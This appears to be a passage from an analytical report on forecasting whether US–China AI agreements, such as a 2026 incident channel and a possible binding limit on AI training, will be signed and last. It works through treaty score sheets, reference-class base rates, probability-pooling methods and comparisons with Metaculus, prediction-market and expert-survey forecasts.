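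A forecaster can sometimes tell from the negotiations which pattern applies. If one side demanded inspections because it distrusted the other, the agreement may be risky, whereas a burdensome promise that both sides volunteered suggests they are sincere. When the negotiating history is unknown, an accord's design should move the forecast only a few percentage points from the base rate.

### A score sheet with eight features

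The sheet below gives an accord two points for each feature it has, one for each it partly has, and zero for each it lacks. All features have equal weight because no study provides better weights. The confidence grade shows how sure a forecaster can be that a feature matters, and no feature has a high grade.

| Feature | Full marks if | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Outsiders could tell whether a party kept the main promise | Better compliance in soft-law case studies, but fewer ratifications in Bernauer and colleagues | Medium |
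| Legal force | It binds the parties under international law | Nyarko's longer-lasting treaties, partly a result of planned expiry | Low |
| Verification | The other parties or an inspector can check the main promise | No clear benefit in the meta-analysis, though rivals rarely accept limits they can't check | Low |
| Enforcement | Violators face sanctions or expulsion | The only clause in the meta-analysis with signs of a benefit | Medium |
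| Reciprocity | Each side can withhold something the other wants | Soft-law case studies and Incidents at Sea | Low |
| Exit terms | Leaving takes at least a year | The two US exits from Paris | Low |
| Standing body | The text provides for regular meetings or permanent staff | The annual reviews under Incidents at Sea | Low |
| Domestic support | Legislatures or the main parties back it, as well as leaders | The test ban, Kyoto and Paris | Medium |

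Seven of the features can be read from the accord's text. The sheet also includes domestic support, which can't be, because without it the sheet would be useless for predicting signature or ratification.

The fourth document scored here is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. The draft accompanied a 2025 book making that argument.

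| Feature | Incident channel | Bletchley Declaration | Council of Europe convention | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Legal force | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Verification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Enforcement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reciprocity | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Exit terms | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Standing body | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Domestic support | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 16 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 14 |

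The incident channel gets full marks only for reciprocity, because either government can stop sending alerts if the other does. It gets one point for precision because the governments could show that the line exists but have not defined an incident. It also gets one point for verification, because each would notice a failed test but not an alert that the other never sent. The AI dialogue could serve as a standing body, although neither government has said it will review the channel.

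The Bletchley Declaration expresses shared concern and an intention to cooperate, and it started a series of summits. It contains almost no other commitments that its signatories could keep or break.

If enough signatories ratify it, the Council of Europe convention would bind its parties. They would meet regularly, and within two years of joining, each would have to report on what it had done. The convention has no sanctions, and a party can leave with about three months' notice. It scores zero for reciprocity because a government that stops protecting its own citizens from harmful AI does little damage to the other parties, and they would gain nothing by doing the same.

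A total score is useful only in comparison with the reference class, since the base rate already reflects how those agreements were designed. The 1998 US–China agreement on maritime safety would score about 12, mostly because it is binding, reciprocal and easy to check, yet half of its annual meetings from 2020 to 2025 did not happen. The incident channel's design is weaker, which is a reason to lower its estimate, but the 1998 agreement's record suggests that design matters less than relations between the two governments. Deducting one or two percentage points is enough, which leaves the forecast in the lower half of the 60% to 70% range.

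### The best text and the least likely signature

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. By comparison, the US export rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at roughly 760 H100s. Under the draft, a new international agency would monitor how the chips were used and could inspect suspicious sites on 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country.

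The penalties are equally strong. The agency's executive council could call for sanctions or require a violator to give up its chips. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb facilities to stop someone from building superintelligence, even in countries that had never joined. A party could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. To deal with outdated thresholds, the agency's head could change them immediately for thirty days, and a majority of the council could then keep the new thresholds.

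These provisions earn the draft 14 points, but they also make the United States and China unlikely to sign it. Each would have one of the council's 15 votes and no veto, so the other members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre over its government's objections. A related version by Scher and colleagues at MIRI starts with a council of just the United States and China, which would remove that obstacle. They acknowledge that their agreement would still give up the US lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

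Trump opposes strong regulation and Amodei opposes a general pause, which suggests that this hasn't changed. A reasonable estimate is a 1% to 2% chance that both governments will sign anything as strict as MIRI's draft by the end of 2028. Good design can't raise the chance of a working treaty above the chance of a signature. Even if the draft had a 90% chance of holding for five years once both countries joined, the chance that they would join and it would hold that long would still be below 2%.

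The Bletchley Declaration had the lowest score of the four, yet both the United States and China endorsed it. Four documents are too few to establish a rule, and governments have sometimes signed very demanding texts, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the INF Treaty. But both leaders strongly supported that treaty, and the US Senate approved it 93 to 5. MIRI's draft lacks such support, which better drafting would not provide.

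Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages. A forecaster should score each stage separately and estimate how likely it is to be signed before considering how well it would work. Early stages would probably score lower and have a much better chance of adoption. Their success would be only modest evidence that later stages would succeed, because governments can accept shared monitoring or an alert line without being willing to stop training their best models.

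## Combining the classes into one probability

For the incident channel, the most relevant classes have success rates from about 57% to 80%. A forecaster has to choose how much weight to give each class, how to average the rates, and what to adjust afterwards. An earlier forecast about AI agreements shows how much those choices can matter.

### Guest's five classes

In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023), Oliver Guest of the think tank Rethink Priorities estimated how long the United States and China would take to agree on limits to dangerous AI training runs. He assumed that policymakers and the public in both countries were already very worried about extreme risks from AI. He started with a weighted average of how long five classes of past agreements had taken. The last column shows each class's weight multiplied by its mean.

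| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms treaties | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
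| All five | 100% | | 4.5 |

The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for two-fifths of the average. Without them, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100%, the average falls to 3.3 years. Guest timed these agreements from the year a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its safeguards agreement took effect, which may include years when nobody was negotiating. But he timed the other classes from the start of talks or the first written proposal until signature.

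Guest then lowered the estimate by half a year, to four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate quickly. Dropping the safeguards class would have lowered it by more than a year.

He separately estimated the chance that serious negotiations would happen, assuming widespread alarm and a strong push by advocates. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what they wanted from China, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. The product is 42%, which he rounded to 40%. He expected such talks to succeed eventually unless a catastrophe came first, but did not estimate how likely they were to finish in time. He based the 60% and 70% figures on introspection because he found no good reference class for how often governments conclude the agreements they propose.

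A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre put the chance of having enough time at 40% or more. Its author first guessed that negotiations would take one to two years, but he adopted Guest's figure of four years because Guest had done more research. A forecaster who averaged the two reports' negotiating times would therefore count Guest's estimate twice.

### Choosing weights and averaging rates

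The simplest method is to weight each class by how closely it resembles the new case, then use the weighted average of the class rates as the forecast. This misleads when the resemblance has little to do with the outcome. For example, the nuclear treaties and the incident channel both involve rival great powers, but a treaty that scraps missiles can fail for reasons that don't affect a telephone line.

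With enough data, a forecaster could learn the weights from past results. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, did this for forecasts made by AI models. They compared 16 groups of models, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and learned the weights on separate data. In 11 groups, some pair of weaker models did better than the strongest model when combined. Adding more models did not consistently help. Nobody has thousands of resolved questions about AI accords, so a forecaster has to set the weights by judgement, but the lack of consistent gains from adding models is a reason not to add classes just to look thorough.

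How to average the rates depends on what they mean. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that a plain weighted average is exactly right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which, provided the weights are the probabilities of the alternatives. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which may mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. Similarly, the incident channel may behave like earlier US–China agreements or like US–Soviet hotlines.

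But the channel belongs to both classes, so a forecaster could also treat each membership as a separate clue. If the clues are independent, the forecaster multiplies the two classes' odds of success and divides once by the odds for such agreements in general. Suppose US–China agreements succeed 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), hotlines 80% (odds of 4), and such agreements in general 70% (odds of 2.33). Multiplying 1.5 by 4 gives odds of 6, and dividing by 2.33 gives odds of 2.57, or 72%. Without the division, the estimate would be 86%, which is too high because both class rates already include the general tendency of such agreements to succeed.

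A third method is to average the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For the same two rates, this gives 71%, compared with 70% for a plain average. Tammet and colleagues show that log-odds averaging is exact in some special cases, including when two sources repeat the same evidence.

The choice of averaging method matters much more for rare events. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% and another gives 50%. The log-odds average is about 3%, while the plain average is 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log-odds averaging takes experts seriously when they give an outcome a low probability. That is sensible if the low probability rests on good evidence. But if it comes from a small class in which, by chance, no agreement succeeded, it can make the combined forecast too low. A rate of exactly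 zero makes the result zero, whatever the rates in the other classes.

Tests on AI forecasters don't show that any one way of combining probabilities is clearly best. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that log-odds averaging does not consistently beat plain averaging. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean, the median and a mean without the extreme forecasts had almost identical errors. These tests combine repeated forecasts of the same question, so they are only indirect evidence about combining reference classes.

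### Correcting small classes

Laplace's rule turns two survivals in three cases into 3/5, or 60%, instead of 67%. It also keeps the estimate below 100% for a class with two successes and no failures. But the rule pulls every estimate toward 50%, which is wrong for outcomes that are nearly certain or very rare. If three attempts at a verified limit on AI had all failed, it would still give the fourth a 20% chance.

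Splitting a class of successes also lowers the estimate. Six successes in six cases give 88% as one class, but if a forecaster divides them into six classes of one case, each class gives 67%, and so does their average.

Partial pooling pulls small classes toward the overall rate instead of 50%. One simple version is (s + k·m)/(n + k), where s is the number of successes in n cases, m is the overall rate and k is the number of imaginary cases added at that rate. With m at 70% and k at 5, three successes in five cases become 65%. A class with the same 60% success rate but 100 cases would barely move. k should be small if the classes really differ and large if they don't, but a handful of small classes provides too little data to tell which is true.

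Partial pooling misleads when a small class differs systematically from the others. China's habit of leaving calls unanswered in a crisis may be a lasting feature of its diplomacy. If so, pulling the US–China rate toward Moscow's record would give too little weight to the most relevant evidence.

### When one treaty belongs to several classes

All these methods can give wrong results if the classes overlap. Guest's fifth class is a subset of his fourth, so every agreement in the fifth affects the average twice. He acknowledged that the overlap also made his range too narrow, because his method treated the classes as independent.

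The soft law class has the same problem, since all eight of its agreements also appear in other classes. If the US–China class gets 45% of the weight and soft law gets 20%, the 2015 cyber pledge gets a total of 45%/5 + 20%/8 = 11.5%, because it is one of five agreements in the first class and one of eight in the second. That may be more than the forecaster intended.

The easiest way to remove the overlap is to assign each agreement to the class that fits the question best and recalculate the rates, which here means leaving out the soft law class. Even without overlap, the agreements may not be independent, since the same two governments signed all the US–Soviet ones. *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that an average of forecasts from overconfident experts with little diversity may still be overconfident, and the same should be true of reference classes.

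### The incident channel

The question is whether the channel will be staffed and in use on 31 December 2028, with public evidence by 31 March 2029. The weights below are judgements based on how well each class fits.

| Class | Successes | Rate after Laplace's rule | Weight | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreements before 2023 | 3 of 5 | 57% | 45% | Same governments, mostly shallow promises |
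| US–Soviet warning agreements | 7 of 8 | 80% | 25% | Same purpose, but a different rival |
| AI bodies and dialogues since 2023 | 2 of 3 | 60% | 20% | Same subject, but very few cases |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties | 6 of 10 | 58% | 10% | Similar rivalry, but binding limits |
| Weighted average | | 64% | 100% | |

The first and last classes count an agreement as a success if it survived for five years after it was signed or agreed. The warning agreements count as successes if they took effect, since neither side seems to have ended any that did. The three AI cases are the network of safety institutes, the UN scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue, and only the dialogue failed. Environmental treaties, export control arrangements and agreements carried out by private firms get no weight, because their successes and failures have little to do with whether two governments staff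 a line.

A log-odds average also gives 64%, so the choice of averaging method doesn't matter here.

The pooled rate needs three adjustments, and the size of each is a judgement.

| Step | Reason | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | | 64% |
| Shorten the period | The question covers 2.3 years, not five | 70% |
| Require public evidence | A working line has about a 90% chance of producing some in time | 63% |
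| Allow for weak design | The channel has no defined trigger or scheduled review | 62% |
| Verification, dual use, commercial stakes and speed | The channel limits no technology, and a failed test is obvious to both sides | 62% |

The first adjustment is to recount the successes in the US–China class at 2.3 years. The cyber pledge was arguably still working then, since its dialogue had met three months earlier. That makes four successes out of five, or 71% by Laplace's rule, and raises the weighted average by six points. The AI cases already cover roughly the right period. A shorter period would lower the nuclear treaties' rate, but only because of ratification delays, which the channel doesn't face.

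News since September gives reasons both to raise the probability and to lower it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, stays narrow and is useful to both. The channel is narrow, since the United States kept chip export controls out of its proposal, according to Stanciuc. But it has no regular meetings, and the "next round" of the AI dialogue that Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced for November apparently did not take place.

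Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information but warns that distrust could hinder it. Analysts in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, name new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to better relations.

These points roughly cancel out, so the forecast stays at 62%. Some of them are also already in the base rates. Godek and Elmgren's main precedent, the maritime consultations, is one of the five US–China cases. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites the gap of more than two years after the Geneva talks, which are the one failure in the AI class. Adjusting the forecast for either would count it twice.

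A reasonable range is 45% to 75%. This is a judgement about the probabilities that other defensible choices could produce, not a statistical confidence interval.

Today's forecast should also equal the average of the forecasts the forecaster might make later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the forecast in mid-2027 would be 75% if the governments have named contact points or announced a test, 45% if officials have not met again, and 60% otherwise. If these three outcomes have chances of 40%, 20% and 40%, the average is 63%. If today's forecast were 50% or 75% instead, at least one of these numbers would have to change.

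### A binding limit on AI training

A second forecast shows how much the probability depends on the type of accord. It covers the chance that the United States and China will sign a binding, verified limit on AI training by the end of 2028, and that five years after signing, the limit will be in force and both countries will still be in the agreement. This needs one estimate for signing and another for whether a signed agreement lasts, because most of the classes contain only agreements that governments signed.

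One starting point for the probability of signature is the recent arms control rate of about one new agreement with independent inspection every ten years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the roughly 25 months left is about 19%. Perhaps one in ten such agreements would be a US–China limit on AI training, which gives 1.9%. Halving the odds to account for dual use lowers this to about 1%.

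Guest's numbers are another starting point. He assumed negotiating time was roughly lognormal, a skewed distribution with a long tail of slow cases. With a median of four years and a 90% interval of two to eight, the chance of finishing within 25 months is about 6%. Multiplying by his 40% chance of serious negotiations gives 2.4%, but only if the widespread alarm he also assumed already exists. It apparently does not, at least in the White House. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Donald Trump spoke against global AI regulation on 19 November.

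A 2% probability of signature seems fair. That is the top of the 1% to 2% range for an agreement as strict as MIRI's draft treaty, chosen because a looser limit would also count.

The chance that a signed limit would last comes from a different set of weights.

| Class | Successes at 5 years | Rate after Laplace's rule | Weight for the channel | Weight for the training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
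| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties | 6 of 10 | 58% | 10% | 50% |
| US–China agreements before 2023 | 3 of 5 | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Agreements carried out by private firms | 3 of 4 | 67% | 0 | 20% |
| Global treaties on the atmosphere | 4 of 5 | 71% | 0 | 10% |
| US–Soviet warning agreements | 7 of 8 took effect | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| AI bodies and dialogues since 2023 | 2 of 3 set up or still meeting | 60% | 20% | 0 |
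| Weighted average | | | 64% | 61% |

The nuclear treaties now get the most weight, since they are the only class of binding limits between rival great powers. Survival has to be measured from signature, because a training limit could easily fail in the Senate, as SALT II did. The class of agreements among private firms now matters too, because private firms would have to carry out the limit. The US–China agreements get less weight because most of them required very little.

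The 61% five-year survival rate still needs an adjustment for commercial stakes, which could double the rate at which governments abandon a costly limit. Environmental treaties and agreements carried out by firms already include such stakes, and the US–China agreements partly do, so about 40% of the weight needs no correction. The formula for avoiding double counting then gives a multiplier of 2/(0.6 + 0.4 × 2), or 1.43. This raises the annual loss of agreements from 9.4% to 13.4% and lowers five-year survival to 49%. Dual use needs no further adjustment because it has already reduced the chance of signature.

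The final forecast is 2% × 49%, or about 1%, with a range of 0.2% to 3% based on judgement. The chance that the limit would still restrain leading developers is lower, because a fixed computing threshold may be out of date within two years.

### Which choices matter most

The table recalculates the channel forecast, changing one choice at a time and keeping the other adjustments.

| Choice | Forecast for the channel |
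|---|---|
| Main weights | 62% |
| Equal weights for the four classes | 60% |
| Warning agreements 50%, US–China agreements 20% | 64% |
| AI cases 50%, US–China 25%, warnings 15% | 58% |
| US–China agreements succeed unless a government formally ends them | 68% |
| US–China agreements fail after any suspension or major breach | 45% |
| A working line has a 75% chance of producing public evidence | 51% |

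Even large changes to the weights move the final probability by only a few points, because the classes give similar probabilities. The definition of success in the US–China class matters most, with a difference of 23 points between the loosest and strictest versions. The chance of public evidence also matters more than any of the weights. A forecaster with extra time should therefore research how often governments confirm that such lines work, rather than refine the weights.

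For the training limit, the final probability depends more on the estimated chance of signature than on how the classes are weighted. Putting all the weight on the nuclear treaties lowers five-year survival to 32% and gives a final probability of 0.6%, while putting it all on the environmental treaties raises survival to 71% and gives 1.4%. Raising the chance of signature from 2% to 5% increases the final probability to 2.5%.

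### Signs of a bad combination

Several mistakes are easy to spot in a finished forecast:

- The forecaster chose the weights after seeing the answer. The channel calculation isn't entirely safe from this, since the estimate of 60% to 70% came before the weights. Equal weights are a useful check because nobody can tune them.
- The classes share members. Adding up each agreement's weight across all classes will reveal this. In the channel calculation, no agreement has more than 9%.
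- An adjustment appears twice, perhaps under different names. One example is deducting points for China's suspension of talks in 2022 when the US–China rate already reflects it.
- The classes measure different things, as with Guest's safeguards agreements.
- One poorly fitting class supplies much of the answer. Leaving out each class in turn shows how much the result depends on it.
- Every adjustment points the same way. This can be legitimate, but it often means that the forecaster stopped looking for reasons on the other side.

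## Checking the result against crowd and expert forecasts

The calculation gave a 62% chance that the incident channel will be staffed and in use at the end of 2028. It gave a 2% chance that the United States and China will sign a binding, verified limit on AI training by then. Other people's forecasts are a useful check because they may reflect information the calculation left out. Several published forecasts address questions similar enough to test the 2%, but nobody seems to have published one on whether the channel will last.

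### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Most of these forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines probabilities submitted by its users. Two of its questions concern an AI regulation treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only that the United States and China sign the treaty, while *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires them to be party to it, which normally means ratifying it too. The later values for both come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects related questions.

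| What has to happen | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries sign an AI regulation treaty before 2030 | Early 2025 | 19 | 35% |
| The same | August 2025 | 26 | 26% |
| Both countries are party to an AI regulation treaty by 2030 | Late 2024 | Not known | 20% |
| The same | August 2025 | 22 | 16% |
| Both countries sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030 | June 2026 | 110 | 5% |
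| Both countries agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | 9% |

All of these questions are still open. The latest available values are from June 2026, so none reflects the September agreement.

Comparing the "signed" and "party" forecasts gives an implied forecast of ratification. If the same people had answered both questions, a 35% chance of signing and a 20% chance of both countries being party would imply a 57% chance that a signed treaty would bind both by 2030. The August figures imply 62%. Both are close to the historical rate for US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties, half of which were in force 2.3 years after signing.

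The "signed" forecast fell by nine points between early 2025 and August. A forecast should fall a little as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. A 35% chance over five years is about 8% a year, and at that rate the forecast would have dropped to 31% or 32% by August from the passage of time alone. More than half of the fall must have another cause. The Trump administration's policy may be one, since the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025.

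The two forecasts from June 2026 are much lower because their questions require an agreement that limits either frontier development or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A treaty that only monitored AI development would satisfy the older questions.

### Prices set by a handful of traders

A prediction market pays a dollar for each correct share, so a price of 38 cents normally means traders see a 38% chance. That reading makes sense only if enough people are trading.

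In May 2026, a market opened on whether Trump or his administration would announce a US–China AI safety channel by 22 May. On 13 May, Struct, a site that displays market trades, showed a latest price of 38 cents for Yes, down from 62 cents about two hours earlier. In the trade that set the new price, one person spent about $8 on Yes and another about $12 on No. By then, the market's seven traders had traded a total of $72. By contrast, Struct's *US x China tariff agreement by May 31* shows 681 traders and $173,000 for a market on tariffs between the same two countries.

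It is unclear how the channel market resolved. Its rules counted a dialogue as well as a channel, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments had agreed at the Beijing summit to hold AI talks. But the rules also required a definite announcement from the American side, although a consensus of credible reporting could settle the question instead. On 25 May, analysts at Fudan University wrote only that the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. A trader could therefore have forecast the summit's outcome correctly and still lost money because of how the rules were worded.

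Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a market with even less trading. *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) concerns whether the two governments will commit to a shared technical test of AI safety by the end of 2027. It showed a 25% chance in April 2026, but nobody had traded, so 25% was probably just the opening price. The explanation published with the question gives a 7% chance. The question is still open.

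In March 2026, Manifold's market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* had nine traders and put the chance of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033 at 23%. Even with more traders, that price would not be a forecast of a US–China accord, because a coalition led by the United States could satisfy the market's rules without China if it committed to enforcing the moratorium on countries outside the coalition.

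### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts about AI between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses. More than 80% of respondents expected the world's AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. On a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement, the average answer was 32. This number rates how coherent respondents expect governance to be, so it should not be read as a 32% chance of a treaty.

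In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents also rated how likely it was that a multilateral treaty would be in force by 2035 with binding obligations on frontier AI and verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. They chose one of five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Brandt and Segal's text doesn't give the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. Even with those percentages, a forecaster would have to guess what probability each person meant by "unlikely".

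When asked what would most likely have driven such a framework if one did emerge, more respondents chose a US–China bilateral agreement than any other option, but this doesn't mean they expected such an agreement. In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call it "a dim prospect".

The same article says that more than 70% of respondents named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change, but the survey did not ask them to name one or to estimate how likely an accident was. It asked how much each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened within three years, and over 70% said an accident would make governance more coherent. About as many said the same of a binding treaty, which would do so almost by definition.

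A forecaster can still use the answer about accidents by supplying the missing probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a serious accident by the end of 2028, and that the chance of a signed limit on AI training is 10% after an accident and 1% without one. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.9%. A forecaster could therefore consistently give a low probability today and a much higher one the day after an accident.

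The treaty questions came in the third of four sections, and 119 people stopped after the second. Those who continued had little time to think, with about four minutes for a section of 14 questions. Of the respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

### Whether these forecasters used base rates

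There is little sign that these crowds looked up how often similar agreements succeed, so their forecasts probably don't repeat that part of the calculation. Metaculus publishes "key factors" for some questions, including *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, where 86 forecasters gave a 35% chance that at least three G7 countries would join such a body. The top factors are American opposition to AI safety agreements and to international oversight, the views of David Sacks, and the possibility that disasters will force governments to cooperate. These concern current politics or possible events, not how often governments have created such organisations. The page also marks American opposition to oversight as making the organisation more likely, which is presumably a mistake.

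The explanation for the 7% forecast on Manifold comes closer. It was written by an automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions, and its argument is that shared technical standards have been much rarer than general communiqués. This is a base rate argument, but it doesn't include any counts.

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and specialists. The participants started with four imagined versions of the world in 2030 and worked out what might lead to each. They were pessimistic about a treaty involving the United States and China, but each question got only five or six answers on average. Scenarios are a good way to find causes that a list of old treaties would miss, but they don't show how common the outcome is, and a detailed story can make an unlikely event feel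 plausible.

The best example of forecasters working from reference classes concerns a different question. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave six professional forecasters and five policy experts data on 35 American innovations and asked whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports how often the government had led the project in each class:

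| Reference class | Led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Megaprojects | 78% |

The plain average of the five classes is 52%. The participants' average forecast was 34%, with experts averaging 40% and forecasters 28%, and the average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. The 34% average falls between the rates for past AI developments and general-purpose technologies, so participants may have given those two classes the most weight. Or they may have started higher and lowered their estimates for reasons specific to AI, such as how fast it is developing.

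Discussion at the workshop hardly changed participants' minds, since their initial estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones. The effect of the data is unknown because all eleven participants had them and there was no comparison group. The workshop shows that forecasters still need a great deal of judgement when reference classes have rates ranging from 23% to 78%.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

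The few AI treaty questions that have resolved were very easy to forecast. Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that the United States and China would be party to an AI treaty by 2025, and the question resolved No. The site awarded the community 98.2 points. Its score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 99% forecast of No would have earned about 98.6. In Metaculus' *US TikTok ban or forced sale*, 11 forecasters also gave a US–China AI treaty 1%, and that also resolved No. These results are almost no evidence of how well the same people can forecast 2030.

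Evidence from other subjects is better, though still thin. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that specialists and well-informed generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and whose borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on the subjects where expertise hadn't helped even in the short run.

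The researchers chose outcomes that change slowly, in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. An agreement with an annual exit rate of 1% fits that range, since it has a 22% chance of ending within 25 years, but at 3% the chance is 53%. The study is therefore mildly encouraging about forecasting the survival of stable treaties, but much less relevant to a new telephone line between rivals. In Tetlock's earlier work, experts forecasting changes of policy and leader one to five years ahead had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates. This gives some support to the calculated 62%, since the channel depends on both policy and leaders.

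Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. The result also depends on a few events. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated that advantage.

They also describe a common error that a forecaster can check for. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year becomes 63% over a century if the years are independent, but people who add the yearly chances get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Metaculus forecasters avoided this error in late 2024. Their forecasts were consistent with each other, though not necessarily right. They gave a signed treaty a 35% chance by 2030, 58% by 2035 and 70% by 2040, which works out at about 8% a year until 2035 and 6.5% a year after that.

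Neither specialists nor good generalists are clearly more trustworthy forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups' 2022 forecasts on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and specialists did equally well. Older long-range forecasts help little because, as Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, points out, many were too imprecise to score or depended on information that nobody can now check.

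### When the crowd and the calculation disagree

The closest crowd forecast to the calculated 2% is from Metaculus, where users in June 2026 gave a 9% chance of a US–China agreement limiting frontier AI development before 2029. Both forecasts run to the end of 2028, but the Metaculus forecast covered about two and a half years, and only 25 months are left. At the same annual rate, the chance for those 25 months would be a little over 7%.

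The remaining disagreement most likely comes from wording, so that is worth comparing first. The 2% forecast is for a binding, verified limit, whereas a joint statement with a number in it might count as an "agreement to limit". If a quarter of the agreements that count would be binding and verified, the crowd's 7% becomes just under 2%, in line with the forecast. If half would be, it becomes nearly 4%. The AGI treaty question supports the lower figure, because its 5% chance before 2030 is equivalent to about 3% by the end of 2028, and a treaty could satisfy it without verification.

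The accuracy of forecasts made just before the September summit can depend on what counts as a deal. Goddard (2026), in *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, relayed a former Trump official's remark to Politico that "there isn't a deal to be had on AI". Within days the two governments had announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The official was wrong if those count as a deal, but right if "deal" meant the grand bargain that Politico was discussing. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. That forecast has held up well.

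If the wording matches and a gap remains, the forecaster should look at how many people made the forecast and who they are. The 9% from 144 people deserves some weight, the old 35% from 19 people deserves less, and a market with seven traders deserves none. A crowd made up mostly of people who follow AI closely may know a lot about models but little about the US Senate or the Chinese foreign ministry.

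The last step is to check what has happened since the crowd answered. The September agreement and the AI companies' calls for a slowdown are reasons to raise the June forecasts, and Trump's November statement against global AI regulation is a reason to lower them.

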